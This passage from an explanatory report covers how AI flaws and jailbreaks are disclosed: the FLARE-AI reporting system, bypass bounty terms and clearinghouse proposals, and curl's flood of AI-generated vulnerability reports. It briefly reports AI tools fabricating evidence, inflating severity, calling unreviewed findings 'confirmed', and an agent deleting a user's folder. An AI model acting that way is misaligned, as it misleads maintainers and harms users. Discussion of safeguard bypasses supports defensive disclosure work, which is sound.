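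Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to reduce this duplication. It accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw, a decision for which they cite their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on which the system builds. They define a flaw as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition closely resembles the second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, except that the policy need not concern security. FLARE-AI would therefore accept a report that an agent had accidentally deleted a user's folder, while most vendors' security programmes would not.

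On the form, reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form redirects reports of such material to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For other reports, the answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and reporters can complete up to 30 to give more detail.

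FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report. The reporter can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from those the system suggests based on the affected model. By default, the system doesn't store the report.

The survey shows why a shared form could help. The 12 existing systems each have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three let reporters remain anonymous. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this is critical for deciding what to handle first.

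According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports into the conventional disclosure system through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle cases. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes.

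The system has little record of use so far. The developers announced its release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), and wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports at the demonstration stage. Security researchers had tried early prototypes on flaws they had already found, which exposed unclear terms and missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports, quicker assessment or more fixes, and Longpre and colleagues list this as future work.

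They also acknowledge several risks. Collecting flaws in one place could attract attackers, although not storing reports reduces that danger. Large companies can connect their own systems to the format more easily than small ones can. Deciding what counts as a flaw involves contested judgements about how AI should behave.

A reporter can send a wrong report to ten recipients as easily as a correct one, and they might all investigate the same nonexistent function. The term "vulnerability" could also mislead them, because Longpre and colleagues define it as conditions that "may lead to an incident", which doesn't require a demonstration. Recipients should therefore check what the reporter tested before relying on the reporter's category.

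Experts disagree about how much AI needs its own disclosure process. CERT/CC has recognised that many of the disclosure challenges it first listed for internet-connected devices are general ones that also affect AI, though in different ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that vulnerabilities in machine learning are often fundamentally different, because data shapes a model's behaviour and faults are hard to pinpoint. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) also calls for a specialised approach to algorithmic flaws.

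Most of the differences affect diagnosis, repair and the decision to close a case. Finding the right contact, agreeing on a disclosure date and warning several suppliers at once are familiar problems that CERT/CC has handled since 1988. Connecting AI reports to its system therefore makes more sense than building a second one.

### Disclosing safeguard bypasses

Many security programmes exclude jailbreaks (safeguard bypasses) because the user attacks only their own session. This is a reasonable way to define a security vulnerability, but it can leave users with nowhere to report a jailbreak that helps people commit serious crimes.

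In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute examined how far vulnerability disclosure could help with bypasses of AI safeguards. Professional Security reported that they suggested principles for two kinds of programme, one that pays for reports of bypasses and one that only receives them. They started from the centre's existing disclosure toolkit and drew on the institute's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a Gray Swan competition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful in the same way as disclosure for ordinary software.

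Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object to the terms of jailbreak bounties. Two companies, including Anthropic, require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements for bypasses involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms cover "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" unless the company consents to disclosure. A researcher who finds an attack that works on several vendors' models may therefore be unable to tell the other vendors. These terms could also prevent publication permanently, whereas ordinary coordinated disclosure only delays it.

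People outside a bounty programme may get no substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. This is one researcher's experience, but the email went to the address xAI gives for model issues.

Google objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a vendor may be able to filter a known technique quickly and still need years to make the model resist new ones. But a vendor can't filter a technique it hasn't heard of, so Google's point is a better argument against a fixed repair deadline than against accepting reports.

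Anthropic's unpaid programme for reporting bypasses of the cybersecurity safeguards on its Fable 5 model has less restrictive terms. It opened after a reported bypass led the US government to suspend access to the model. Anyone can submit a bypass without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors and publish after coordinating the timing. The programme doesn't cover weapons, where publishing details could do harm long after a fix if other models remain vulnerable.

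Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent clearinghouse. It would receive bypasses year-round, grade them by one standard, notify every affected developer and relevant government body at the same time, and help researchers publish after a limited delay. Developers would fund the rewards and would have to accept an outsider's judgement of severity. The clearinghouse would also hold working attacks that criminals and governments would want to steal.

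Some developers may prefer not to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' concern that written evidence of a known risk could help people sue for negligence. The nearest thing to a clearinghouse for now is an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

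### More reports than people can check

Better reporting routes will also bring in more reports, and maintainers already have too many. The CVE Program held a forum on AI-assisted discovery on 30 July 2026, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants surveyed during the event complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated reports, which describe things that don't exist. Some said the number of reports had increased at least tenfold. The organisers treated the survey as a trial, and people with a backlog were probably more likely to attend, so the survey is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

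Participants disagreed about whether reports were getting better. Several thought obvious junk was disappearing, but that the reports replacing it looked professional even when they were wrong. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described both useful submissions and ones with fabricated evidence, and said researchers should confirm findings before sending them. He added that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, especially when a model produces a score without working through the criteria.

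Stig Palmquist, who works with maintainers of Perl software, asked for only the detail needed to understand and reproduce a problem, because long AI-written reports make even real findings hard to assess. He and Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation both called for reports to include a proof of concept, tests and a proposed patch. A maintainer can check in minutes that a test fails before the patch and passes after it.

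Patches need checking too. Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though the company's staff still review every fix. Ken Williams of Broadcom, describing a different organisation and different tools, warned that a model can find a real vulnerability but recommend a weak fix.

The curl project describes the same shift in its main problem, from junk reports to the number of reports. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was more than double that of earlier years. Almost all of them involved AI, and curl confirmed 15% to 16% as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024. If the share is the same and the volume has more than quadrupled, the team has over four times as many real vulnerabilities to fix and other reports to answer.

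In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, most with a program to reproduce the problem. The maintainers judged them as follows:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The service found something worth fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but was right to call it a vulnerability in only five (11%). Curl had recently raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with April's figures. The one completely wrong report included a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

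Duplicate reports also weaken the case for secrecy. If five researchers find the same flaw with similar tools, an attacker may well have found it too, and a long private period protects users less. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Its maintainers accept that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws. They still handle serious flaws in private.

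### How strict intake should be

Rules based on who sent a report have worked badly. According to LWN, curl tried banning people who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Accepting reports only from established researchers would be harder to evade, but most of curl's reports come from people who have never sent it one before, so the rule would also block reports of real vulnerabilities.

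Checking the content of a report is fairer. At the CVE forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a system that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. It then assesses the report's quality against the project's own policy and summarises it for a maintainer. The existence check should reject a report that cites an invented function without penalising a beginner whose report cites a real one. MINT is still in development, and a person makes the final decision.

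Requiring a proof of concept, a test and a patch with every report would exclude some people who can recognise a flaw but can't repair it. AI tools make all three easier to produce, but Williams pointed out that the most capable models cost money and aren't equally available. A strict requirement could therefore favour researchers with large budgets over a user who notices that her agent has shown her somebody else's mail.

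A project could require only what almost any honest reporter can supply: the version, what they did, what happened, and a short explanation in their own words of who could exploit the flaw and what that person would gain. Maintainers would review reports with a reproducible test first. They would spend a few minutes checking each of the others for a specific piece of code and a plausible attacker, and ask once for anything missing. If the reporter doesn't reply, the maintainer should close the report as "not enough information" rather than "not a vulnerability", because the next person to find the flaw may read the verdict.

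Even this may be too much for a small team. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and its maintainers returned rested. Nobody had to assign an emergency CVE identifier while they were away. The maintainers don't know whether attackers benefited, and a project whose users face frequent attacks would take a bigger risk by refusing reports for a month.

### When to publish each kind of claim

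The right time to publish depends on what the researcher has established and on how much the publication would help an attacker:

| Claim | When to publish | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A risk pattern across many unnamed products | At once | Data that would identify products which might be exploitable |
| A risk pattern in a named product | At once if the supplier already documents it or no outsider could plausibly reach it; otherwise after private notice | The exact location, until the supplier has had time to check |
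| A reachable flaw, a working exploit or a confirmed vulnerability | With the fix, or on the announced date | The full exploit, until users have had time to upgrade |
| An attack on several vendors' models | On one date for all of them | The exact wording, while it still works |
| Exploitation by attackers | As soon as users can do something about it | Victims' identities and details that would help other attackers |

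Researchers can immediately publish a count such as "400 projects pass model output to `eval`", because developers already know that the pattern is dangerous and the count doesn't identify the projects. But a list of the projects sorted by how easily outsiders can reach the code would help attackers choose targets, even if the researcher calls every entry unconfirmed. Releasing the scanner's rule may help attackers almost as much when the pattern is rare and the code is public.

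A researcher who privately reports a risk pattern doesn't have to wait 90 days before publishing it. She could give the supplier two weeks to say whether outsiders can reach the code, and extend the deadline if they can. If hundreds of projects are affected, she should start with those that seem most exposed and ask each team how it wants to receive several findings. Sending every report on the same morning would meet the notice requirement, but the teams wouldn't have a real chance to respond.

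If a supplier replies that the behaviour is intended and won't change, the researcher has no fix to wait for and can publish once the supplier has had a chance to explain its position. The published report should include that explanation and anything users can do to protect themselves.

Faster disclosure is justified when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps users from defending themselves. Users can be warned early to turn off a tool or restrict access without being told how the attack works. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also require the manufacturer to notify authorities within 24 hours, but that report doesn't replace a warning to users.

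### How to word the claim

A public claim should describe what somebody did before it describes what might follow. For a risk pattern, a researcher could write, "Release 2.3.1 runs the model's filter expression as code. We have not tested whether an email from a stranger can change that expression." The wording "could allow attackers to take over your computer" would be technically defensible, but most readers would assume that somebody had checked.

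A report that describes a finding as "confirmed" should say who confirmed it. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in curl that an AI system had labelled "confirmed", only one of which survived review. Writing "the model reported five vulnerabilities and curl's security team accepted one" takes few extra words and shows readers who made each judgment.

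Claims about hosted agents need a date. "Fixed" should mean that the vendor has removed the cause. If a filter only stopped the reported attack email, the researcher should write that the email no longer worked in a stated number of attempts.

Firmis's headline for its scan of agent repositories, *9 Verified Exploit Chains Across 8 Agent Frameworks*, needs more than a date. On the evidence that the company published, an accurate sentence would be:

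Firmis found nine possible attack routes in eight agent frameworks through static analysis, but it has not published a test of any of them.

The next sentence should list the versions that Firmis scanned.
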